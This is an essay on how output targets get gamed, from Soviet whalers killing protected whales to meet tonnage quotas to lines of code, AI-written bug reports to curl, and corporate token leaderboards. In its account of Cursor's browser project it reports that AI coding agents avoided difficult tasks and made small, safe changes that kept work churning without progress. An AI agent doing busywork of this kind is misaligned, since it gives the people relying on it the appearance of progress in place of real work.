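The illegal Soviet whaling came to light partly by accident. According to Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception* (2009), a South African biologist complained in 1992 that he had too few right whale fetuses for a paper on pregnancy. An American colleague mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, a Russian whale biologist, who said he could supply data on several hundred. Hunting right whales had been banned since 1935. Yablokov, by then an adviser to President Yeltsin, announced the illegal whaling at a conference in Texas in 1993, and other Soviet biologists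 helped correct the record.

Even the secret documents do not always agree. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2013) compares reports on the *Dalniy Vostok* for 1967. The production report listed 4,785 whales, while the scientists and inspectors listed 5,097. The production report left out all 132 right whales, 124 gray whales and 43 blue whales. People who had worked on the fleets said the scientists' and inspectors' figures were the true ones, so the paper uses those. It estimates the sperm whale catch for a few years in which true figures were not available.

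Independent evidence also appeared long before anyone opened the archives. In 1965 the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that humpbacks were dying faster than the known catches could explain. He concluded that somebody was killing large numbers illegally, but nobody at the IWC pursued the matter.

In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand. Shore whaling stations in both countries closed for lack of whales. Fifty years later, Oceania's humpbacks were still few and were not recovering as biologists had expected. Nineteenth-century whalers had already badly depleted the right whales in the eastern North Pacific, and Soviet crews probably killed most of those that remained. A later estimate put the population at 30. Humpbacks and southern right whales have done better in most other places where biologists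 study them.

The false figures also did harm. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed many undersized female sperm whales but reported large males. IWC members concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards females, even though females were the ones being overhunted.

### Inspectors on a bonus

The convention required every factory ship to carry a national inspector. The Soviet inspector worked for the same ministry as the whalers, received the same production bonuses and spent seven or eight months at sea with people whose pay he could reduce. According to Berzin, the inspectors' manual ended with an instruction to do everything they could to help meet the catch target. If an inspector still interfered, the crew could get him drunk, or invite him to spend a day on a catcher boat and then order the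 boat away for a week. The commander of two of the Antarctic fleets had his son appointed an inspector.

Fines were rare and small. One inspector's report from 1968 lists 869 illegally caught whales and 91 fines, which averaged 17 roubles. Whaling staff earned about 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses.

Some inspectors did try to stop the illegal catches. In 1968 those on the *Dalniy Vostok* banned the killing of undersized sperm whales and asked Moscow what to do, since the fleet was finding hardly any others. A vice-minister told them to work with the captains towards the "unconditional fulfillment of the plan target". Later two telegrams arrived together, one from a senior official who objected to the illegal catches and one from two officials who suggested adding 12,000 tonnes to the plan. The inspectors chose to warn the captains strictly, and the fleet caught nothing for three days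 before the killing resumed.

By that time no fleet in the area could have met the plan without breaking the rules. Two years earlier, the *Dalniy Vostok* had missed its target even though 73 per cent of its catch was illegal.

Scientists had even less influence than inspectors. They sailed with nearly every fleet, and their reports warned year after year that the whales were running out, but Berzin suspects most officials never read them. Yuri Mikhalev, a young biologist, and some colleagues complained to the ministry until the minister, Ishkov, summoned them to Moscow. Mikhalev told Clapham and Ivashchenko that Ishkov offered to stop the whaling the next day if the group could say what would replace the whale products in the Five-Year Plan. When Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov answered that their grandchildren could not remove him from his job.

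### What stopped it

In 1955 Norway proposed putting foreign observers on factory ships, but the Soviet Union resisted for years, and the IWC only introduced the scheme in 1972. Large-scale illegal whaling then ended, though some cheating continued. The observers on Soviet ships came from Japan's whaling industry, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, so some had reason to look away. Others could be distracted with food and vodka for the half hour or so that a crew needed to cut up a whale. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

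The observers also arrived when there were far fewer whales left to hunt. Fleet scientists had written in 1967 that the industry was already having to cut its targets. Between 1975 and 1979 the Soviet Union broke up or reassigned four of its five remaining whaling fleets. The last one stopped in 1987, after the IWC had voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling and the fleet had become too expensive to keep. The effect of the observers is hard to separate from that of the shortage of whales, but there is no sign that the ministry ever gave up gross output because it recognised that it was a bad measure.

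### Heavy glass and a giant nail

Other Soviet industries had similar trouble. Factories made sheet steel too heavy because planners set its targets in tonnes. The economist Alec Nove writes in *Problems and Prospects of the Soviet Economy* that window glass was too thick when the plan was in tonnes, and became too thin after planners changed the unit to square metres.

Nove attributes the problem to the planning system rather than to stupid planners. Soviet enterprises made about 12 million different products, and planners could not specify the thickness of every pane, so they had to set one target for "window-glass". Officials supervising the factories also needed the plan to succeed, and often adjusted it during the year to match what factory managers were likely to produce.

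Targets in tonnes could also discourage better products. According to Time's *Business*, the chemical industry reportedly could not replace its rusting iron pipes with plastic ones, because any factory that made the lighter pipes would have fallen behind its quota. Time's *Russia* describes a Moscow cable factory whose workers saved 260 tonnes of copper in a year. This left the factory with too little scrap metal to meet its scrap quota, and it had to pay a fine equivalent to $102,000. Berzin writes that some workers elsewhere made metal shavings on purpose, because the plan included a figure for shavings.

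The best-known example, the factory that met its target by making a single giant nail, is a joke from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, probably from 1954. Cranes hold up the nail while a worker asks who needs it, and the manager replies that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan. The milder story, of a factory that made only tiny nails when its target was set by number and only large ones when it was set by weight, is more plausible. *Newsweek* told it in 1957 about a factory in Kuibyshev, but that doesn't establish that it happened.

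Despite failures like these, Soviet industry grew for decades under output targets, and a largely rural country became an industrial power. This does not prove that the targets caused the growth, since other countries industrialised without them. But Nove considers Soviet planning reasonably effective in steel, oil and especially electricity. These industries had priority when supplies were short. Electricity was also easy to plan, because every kilowatt-hour is the same and planners could estimate how many the country would need.

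A tonne counted toward the target could be fresh meat or a rotting carcass, and catching it could reduce the next year's supply. This may not have mattered much in the first years after the war, when whales were still fairly plentiful in many places and the country was short of fat. A crude push for volume probably did some good then, as it can for a team starting from very little. The targets did more harm as whales became scarcer.

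### What the target explains

Greed and weak regulation are enough to explain why whalers overhunted, since countries without a Gosplan to set production targets also killed far too many whales. Clapham and Ivashchenko put the other nations' catch in the Southern Hemisphere during the twentieth century at more than two million. The IWC set its limits too high, and its members could block stricter ones. Japanese coastal whalers also falsified their figures, though on a smaller scale. A whale in the open sea belonged to nobody, so a crew that spared it might only be leaving it for a competitor. Soviet officials gave this as an excuse when whalers or scientists asked awkward questions.

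The production targets only partly explain why the Soviet Union expanded when it did. By the end of the 1950s, Norwegian and British owners were selling their factory ships because there were too few whales in the Antarctic to make a profit. Between 1959 and 1963, the Soviet Union added five fleets. National pride was part of the reason, and two of the new factory ships were the largest ever built. But a planning system based on the previous year's tonnage, with no requirement to make a profit, also gave officials little reason to stop.

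The waste is the best evidence that the target mattered. A private company may be careless with carcasses, but it earns nothing from a whale thrown overboard whole, whereas a Soviet crew could earn a bonus for it. Japanese factory ships processed their whales much more thoroughly, while Soviet crews in some periods took only the blubber. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* calls the slaughter perplexing because most environmental crimes have an obvious payoff. The crews did have a payoff, but it depended much more on the weight they recorded than on how useful the whale was.

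Greed is therefore still part of the explanation. The whalers wanted their bonuses and the officials wanted to keep their jobs, and the target determined what each had to do. Weak regulation is also part of it, since Gosplan kept setting targets after 1972, but with foreign observers on board the fleets could no longer meet them by killing thousands of protected whales.

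## Lines of code as a measure of software progress

Managers have long judged how much work a programmer has done by counting *lines of code*, the lines of text that make up a program. Like the tonnes of whale that Soviet whalers reported, this count includes material that nobody needs. Whalers still had to catch a whale before they could record it, but AI tools can now write a line of code at almost no cost.

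### Lines produced and lines spent

Lines of code are easy to count, and counting them suits the idea that programming is a kind of manufacturing. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked that idea in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). He argued that people treated programs as devices like any others, and programmers as the craftsmen who made them. From there it was a small step to measuring productivity in lines per month. Dijkstra thought this a very costly unit because it encourages "insipid code". He wrote that if lines are counted at all, they should be treated as an expense, as "lines spent" and not "lines produced".

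The best-known protest against the measure came from Bill Atkinson, who wrote the drawing software for Apple's Lisa, an early computer with a graphical screen. In 1982 the Lisa's managers began asking programmers to report how many lines they had written each week. Atkinson thought this was silly. He had just rewritten the code that calculates irregular areas of the screen, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter. MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) attributes the improvement to a simpler and more general algorithm. According to the Computer History Museum's *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*, he put "-2000" on the form, and a few weeks later the managers stopped asking him to fill it out.

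A made-up example shows how a program can improve by getting shorter. An online shop delivers to 30 countries, and its program calculates the delivery charge for each in a separate block of six lines, 180 lines in all. Every block does the same calculation with a different rate. A programmer puts the 30 rates in a table, one per line, and writes the calculation once, in six lines. The program now has 36 lines and charges the same prices. Changing the shop's handling fee now takes one edit instead of 30, which removes the risk of missing a country and charging the wrong price there. A manager who measures progress by lines of code would record this improvement as a loss of 144 lines.

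A shorter program is not always better, however. Tests and checks for faulty input add lines but are usually worth having, and a very terse program can be hard to read. Line count is a problematic measure of progress because good work can raise or lower it.

### When typing stopped being the limit

When people typed every line, padding a program took some effort, which limited how much one person could add in a week. AI tools removed this limit in stages. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2022, suggested the next few words or lines as a programmer typed. Later tools could write and edit whole files with the programmer, and the newest are agents that take a task and work on it alone. A programmer writing for Google Cloud describes watching an agent produce a thousand lines by lunchtime, and says the constraint is now the people who must review, test and integrate the code.

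Some companies present the extra volume as progress. *The State of AI Coding*, a report by Greptile, which sells AI code review, shows lines per developer growing from 4,450 to 14,148 and calls the tools a "force multiplier". The line count would also have grown if developers had started copying the delivery charge 30 times, so the increase doesn't by itself show progress.

Another popular figure is the share of code that AI writes. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-generated functions in more than 30 million code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. This is a reasonable measure of how widely people use the tools, but it doesn't show well how much they gain from them, because verbose code raises the share.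 If a programmer writes 100 lines and an AI tool takes 300 lines to do an equal amount of work, the tool's share is 75 per cent although it has done half the job. Some companies use a measure even further removed from results and count the tokens their employees use. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and they are the unit in which use of the models is billed.

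### A browser in a million lines

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced that hundreds of AI agents had built a web browser from scratch in about a week. Cursor's account of the project, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin), reports that the agents wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files and used trillions of tokens. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works". His announcement drew over six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

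The programmer Simon Willison, whose comments appear in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), found that Google's homepage looked mostly correct, although the name on the tab was garbled, the buttons had the wrong style, and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and said he might have been off by three years.

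Browsers are unusually easy to judge by results, because public test suites check whether a browser handles web pages correctly. Willison calls these suites the "cheat code" for such a project. Lin gives the number of lines and files and includes a screenshot, but reports no score on any of the suites. A million lines is a fair indication of how long the agents could keep going, which was part of what Cursor wanted to find out, but a much weaker indication of how good the browser was.

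Lin reports that the agents in an earlier design were very busy but achieved little. All of them had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which each had to lock while using it. Twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. These changes would have increased a count of edits, but they left work "churning for long periods of time without progress".

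Cursor then divided the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and at the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue. Lin says that this solved most of the coordination problems, and that new agents could find their way around the code despite its size.

In another Cursor experiment, an agent rewrote the video rendering in one of the company's products, and Cursor accepted the code for release. Cursor reported that the new version was 25 times faster. Like Atkinson's factor of six, this figure measures the effect of the change, regardless of whether the program grew or shrank.

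### Timing the same task with and without AI

Researchers who want to know whether AI makes programmers more productive need a measure that extra code cannot inflate. Several earlier field studies found increases of 14 to 51 per cent in lines of code, saved changes or submitted changes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can raise all of these without raising productivity, by making code more verbose or leading people to split their work into smaller pieces.

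Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers of *open-source* software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, writing more code could not make a developer look faster.

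| Change in the time needed when AI was allowed | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | −24% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster. An organisation that stops counting lines and instead asks its programmers how productive they feel may therefore be no better informed. The trial was small, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent slower, and its participants knew their own code extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned that it did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would do no better.

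Later models probably did better. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers returning from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

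The second trial had a new problem because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them held back some tasks for fear that the coin flip would assign those tasks to be done without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did something else while an agent worked. METR (2026) concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and only weak evidence of its size. A re-analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the speed-up at between 5 and 25 per cent, depending on the task and the developer.

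### From code written to software used

Two large studies from 2026 follow the extra code through the later stages of production. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compares what the two did next. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

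| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The developers wrote about 13 times as much code for each release as they would have without the tools. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work that remains at each stage. Their model has a number, the *elasticity of substitution*, for how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In the simplest version of such a model, with one stage and equal weights, output is

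Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of code, H is the human effort, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If both start at 1 and only the code doubles, output rises by 21 per cent. If the code increases tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, and no further increase in code can push it noticeably higher. Reviewing and testing then limit the result almost completely.

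Users seem to have gained even less than the number of releases suggests. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. It is unclear from the data whether the apps are poor or people need time to discover them.

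*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies, whose software is mostly missing from the GitHub data. It compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. These increases are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because the study counted a whole company as an adopter even if some of its staff hardly used the tools.

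Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that each company marked as complete. Neither number rose significantly after companies adopted agents, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. People can also make a task bigger or smaller, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The tasks had not become longer. However, reviews took more time and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes went back for revision.

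In both studies, the count of lines mainly exaggerated the gain, by a very large amount on GitHub. Neither study shows proxy failure in the strict sense, because the developers on GitHub released somewhat more software and the companies did not complete less work.

The evidence on defects is weaker. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only from ratings and downloads. Dubach cites a test by the security company Veracode in which 45 per cent of the code from more than 100 language models contained a common type of security flaw. However, Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, and newer models may do better. Dubach also cites a report that the average number of known vulnerabilities in a company's code rose from 280 to 581 in a year. The code may have got worse, or people with AI tools may be finding old flaws faster.

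### The people who have to read it

Finding flaws faster also creates problems, as the maintainers of curl know well. Curl is an open-source program for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations and a small team of maintainers led by Daniel Stenberg. For years the project ran a *bug bounty*, which paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). This worked while it took a person considerable time to find a flaw or invent a plausible one.

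In 2025, AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist began to overwhelm the team. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) include a typical one, which cited a function that was not in the code and a crash that had never happened. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

Then the reports got better. By April the false ones had almost disappeared, and the share that were real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 per cent, about the same as before AI. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) still expected the maintainers' overload to get worse, because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By May there was more than one a day (Stenberg, quoted in Willison 2026). At that rate, the team would confirm roughly one vulnerability a week and examine about six other reports to find it.

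Better reports also take longer to process. Maintainers who have seen a few fabricated crashes can dismiss another quickly, but a detailed and technically correct report can take hours or days to assess. Stenberg's slides describe the reports as "Easy to generate, hard to process". They rarely include a fix, and they run to hundreds of often repetitive lines. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that all of the several hundred reports curl had received in the preceding months involved AI. He rejects the advice in his title, since ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed.

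Many of the flaws are real but hardly matter. AI models find them by trying strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, often in a sequence that no real program would use. The curl team cannot dismiss these flaws, because if it refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in the public catalogue, somebody else can appeal to have it listed. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that handling such cases protects no users and makes work for everyone who has to act on the listing.

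In October 2026 about ten reports a day arrived over one weekend and the days after it. At three hours each, these would keep nearly four people busy full time. The team decided that from 26 October it would handle all but the serious reports in public, hoping that more people would share the work. Stenberg presented the change as a way to survive and conceded that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

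The team also limited the volume of pull requests directly. Pull requests made with AI had risen steeply, and some contributors seemed not to understand the changes their agents had written. Each contributor may now have only two pull requests open at a time, with or without AI, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. The cap makes contributors finish one change properly before they submit more.

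When Stenberg asked other open-source projects whether they had seen the same trend in security reports as curl, more than 25 said they had, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. He calls the poll unscientific, and projects with no such problem had less reason to answer.

### AI-written code and the pace of AI research

AI companies use AI heavily to write code, and many people expect this to speed up AI research. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports on an interview published on 29 November 2026 in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its successors.

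He also said it had contributed to the company's faster launch schedule. But counting releases is another way of counting outputs, and a company can release models more often while each one improves less on the one before.

A better test would be whether the models' abilities are improving faster than they did before AI wrote much of the code. This test could still understate AI's contribution. If each advance is harder than the last, AI may contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its former rate.

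Outsiders have trouble measuring how much AI speeds up research at AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at Anthropic. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

### The case for more code

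More code often means more working software. A 30 per cent rise in releases would be a large gain in most industries, and an app with a dozen users may be very useful to them. Quartz (2026) notes that code may ship weeks or months after it is written, and that autonomous agents only became widely available in mid-2025, so Demirer and colleagues measured an early stage of their adoption.

The models have also improved greatly since the trials. The tasks in METR's first trial took about two hours, while leading models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

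METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) measures progress by the speed of a finished program instead of the amount of code. METR gave participants eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, and randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covers a single task and does not compare AI with no AI, but since the measure is program speed, extra lines of code could not have produced the gain.

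Better models may also weaken Dijkstra's argument. A line of code is a burden mainly because people have to read, check and change it. If AI can do that work reliably, a million lines are less of a burden than they would be to a human team. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and colleagues expect improving AI to ease the human bottlenecks they found.

So far, AI review has not done this for curl. The project already uses AI tools to analyse its code and review changes. In early November it also joined a scheme in which Anthropic scans important open-source software, and received 45 findings in one file. By the middle of the month the maintainers considered five of them vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs. The scan found real problems, but somebody had to sort through them. In his weekly letter of 14 November 2026, Stenberg called making room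 to develop curl "a challenge these days".

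## Token leaderboards: AI use as a measure of productivity

In 2025 and 2026 several large technology companies ranked their employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are an input, like a factory's electricity, whereas lines of code are at least something a programmer has produced. An AI agent that fails at a task ten times uses more tokens than one that succeeds at the first attempt. People in the industry began to talk of *tokenmaxxing*, which means using as many tokens as possible, either in the belief that more use brings more value or to raise the count.

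### Why companies counted tokens

Many programmers distrusted the AI tools their managers had paid for. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) cites a survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, in which about 30 per cent of developers trusted AI output "a little" or "not at all". The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*) that some incentive was necessary, because most people won't try a new way of working without one.

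Tokens were easy to count because AI suppliers already metered them for billing. In *The Pulse*, Gergely writes that in 2025 the e-commerce company Shopify built the earliest leaderboard he knows of. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, wanted to celebrate the heaviest users if they were doing great work, and to find out what someone spending $1,000 a month was building. AI tools were weaker then, and the leaderboard gave people a reason to try them.

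By the spring of 2026 some executives were treating heavy AI use as a sign of a good engineer. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". If that is right, Meta was paying twice as much for at least five times the work. But the claim is about one engineer, and Bosworth did not say how he measured the gain.

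Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the best-known figures in March 2026. The transcript of the All-In podcast *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026) records him proposing a "thought experiment" in which he asks an engineer who earns $500,000 a year, "at the end of the year", how much they spent on tokens. He said he would be "deeply alarmed" by anything under $250,000. He compared such an engineer to a chip designer who insists on paper and pencil, but did not explain why the right amount was half a salary. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) reports him saying that something is wrong if a "$500K engineer isn't burning $250K in tokens", but doesn't mention that the sum was yearly. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to generate tokens, so it gains when token use rises.

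### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

A Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, or roughly 500 million words, more than anyone could read in a month. The top employee used 281 billion, about 400 times the average.

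Nobody outside Meta knows what this cost. Gergely estimates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which works out to $15 per million tokens. Munis uses $5 per million for the top user, whose bill would have been $1.4 million. At that rate, the total is about $300 million. Meta probably gets a discount, but Gergely thinks the real figure could still be over $100 million.

The board closed in April 2026, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. According to a notice on the page, it was "meant to be a fun way for people to look at tokens" and was closing because somebody had shared its data outside the company. The notice did not mention waste, and neither did Meta, which said that the employee had taken the board down without being asked to by the company.

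Unnamed Meta engineers told Gergely that many colleagues ran an agent that used enormous numbers of tokens for little or no result. They also said the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, which anyone could check because the prompts were visible. One engineer blamed careless AI-generated code for some of the company's outages.

Another engineer suspected that Meta wanted more AI use for its own sake, because records of real programming work could help train its next coding model. If so, the token count was much closer to Meta's goal than it seemed. But records of agents doing pointless tasks would presumably be poor training data.

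### Amazon's two measures

Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. A developer could meet this target with one sensible question a week, and any further use did not count towards it. Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, with no upper limit. High scorers received badges for their internal profiles.

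Some employees responded by giving agents work nobody needed. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report in which one employee described "so much pressure to use these tools." The employee said some colleagues ran MeshClaw, an in-house program for creating agents, purely to raise their token use.

Amazon withdrew KiroRank on 29 May 2026. It told employees that the leaderboard had served its purpose, since AI use was now widespread. A spokesperson said that employees had created it as a test version and that it was never "a formal or approved tool". According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), Amazon said that it does not require teams to use AI or treat employees' use as a performance metric, though it monitors tokens to understand costs.

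Several employees told 404 Media they suspected a different reason: the board was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Some admitted cheating. One cheated after hearing in a performance review that they did not use AI enough, and called automating the prompts "the most fun I've had at work".

The company's senior vice-president Dave Treadwell came fairly close to agreeing with them when he told staff that the board had been built with good intentions but had created extra costs. He also asked employees not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", or AI-generated code that is actually useful. This measure is closer to the goal than a token count.

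### Microsoft and Salesforce

Microsoft had a token leaderboard from January 2026. Some of its most senior engineers were in the top five, although people at their level had generally written little code before. Vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings reached the top 20. This may have been a good sign, if AI had let them build things again.

A newer Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they used tokens mainly to avoid attracting attention. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, and got the answers ten times more slowly. The engineer also had it build prototypes of features that nobody planned to release, and gave it tasks that would have been faster to do by hand, which it failed at. The prototypes and failed tasks may appear on a dashboard as experimentation. Asking the AI instead of reading the documentation made the engineer less productive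 while raising the measure of productivity, which is proxy failure in the strict sense, at least for that work.

An engineer at Salesforce, which makes business software, described a small program that showed employees their own spending on AI tools and the minimum the company expected. The monthly minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. The company also set maximum limits, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button. Some employees met the minimum by asking an AI tool to build something unrelated to their jobs.

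Salesforce employees could also look up what any colleague had spent. Many found the average and aimed slightly above it. This creates a feedback loop, because the average rises when everyone aims above it. If each employee aims for 5 per cent above last month's average, the average grows by about 80 per cent in a year, even if nobody wants to win or has more work to do.

Meanwhile, Salesforce was promoting its own measure, the "Agentic Work Unit", which is supposed to count completed work regardless of how much computing it took.

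### Why an unofficial measure changed behaviour

Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their reviews, but employees did not believe it. "Managers are looking at it," one told the Financial Times. An employee who had been told in a review that they used AI too little had good reason to agree.

The assurance could have worked only if employees had fully believed it. The company pays for wasted tokens, so employees can inflate their counts at almost no expense to themselves. An employee with a low count may seem to resist AI, and the Microsoft engineer, who was worried about job security, feared this. Even a small chance that a manager will use the count is therefore enough reason to inflate it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's building contractor responds in the same way to a tiny bonus for punctuality.

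Companies had also promised to reward impact from AI, which was hard to tell apart from heavy use. Meta's head of personnel had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January the company introduced much larger bonuses for its best performers. Employees had no agreed way to show impact, but they could easily show a token count.

Some people competed because they enjoyed it, rather than for money or out of fear. In many of the comments under Amazon's announcement, people asked for the leaderboard back.

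LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) quotes Ankit Jain, the founder of a software company, who thinks counting tokens was reasonable and the mistake was "letting an onboarding metric be used for performance-management". He is probably right about the early boards, but Amazon's experience suggests that a company cannot keep the two uses separate just by announcing that they are.

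All this evidence of gaming comes from a small number of people, most of them anonymous. It shows that some employees deliberately wasted tokens, and roughly how, but not what share of Meta's 60 trillion tokens was waste.

### Uber's budget

According to Fortune (2026), Uber ranked its teams by their total use of AI tools and spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, says the money ran out in the first quarter. If it lasted four months, Uber was spending at three times the planned rate. The budget may have been too low even for the useful work, so the overspending alone doesn't prove waste.

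Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the rising use of Claude Code with, say, 25 per cent more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, although he allowed that more might be getting finished. Studies of developers using AI coding tools found a similar gap between code written and software released.

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). An engineer who reached the limit on two tools every month would spend $36,000 a year, about a seventh of what Huang wanted to see.

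Other companies had similar bills. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that token costs at the businesses her firm advises were doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month, which no manager had planned for. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also limiting use by mid-June. Microsoft executive Jay Parikh wrote to staff that tokenmaxxing was "not what we are optimizing for" and warned that divisions would receive targets and could face restrictions.

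### Whether caps repeat the error

A low token count is no better evidence of useful work than a high one, so capping tokens may repeat the leaderboard's mistake in reverse. Neely (2026) argues in *Govern AI value, not the token allowance* that a flat limit gives too few tokens to people who have learned to use AI well and too many to those who haven't.

Suppose one engineer spends $300 a month on tokens and gets $200 worth of work from them, while another spends $3,000 and gets $9,000 worth. A monthly cap of $1,500 per engineer does not affect the first, who is losing the company money. If the value of the second engineer's work falls in proportion to the spending, the company saves $1,500 and loses $4,500 worth of work. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because an engineer with a limit will drop the least useful tasks first.

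Still, a cap differs from a leaderboard in two ways. Companies want to spend less money, other things being equal, but hardly any want tokens for their own sake. A cap also doesn't reward people for staying far below it. Under a cap, an engineer who needs $400 worth of tokens has no reason to use $200 or $1,400 worth. A company that ranked its staff by how little they spent would repeat the leaderboard's error, since people could win by refusing to use AI when it would help.

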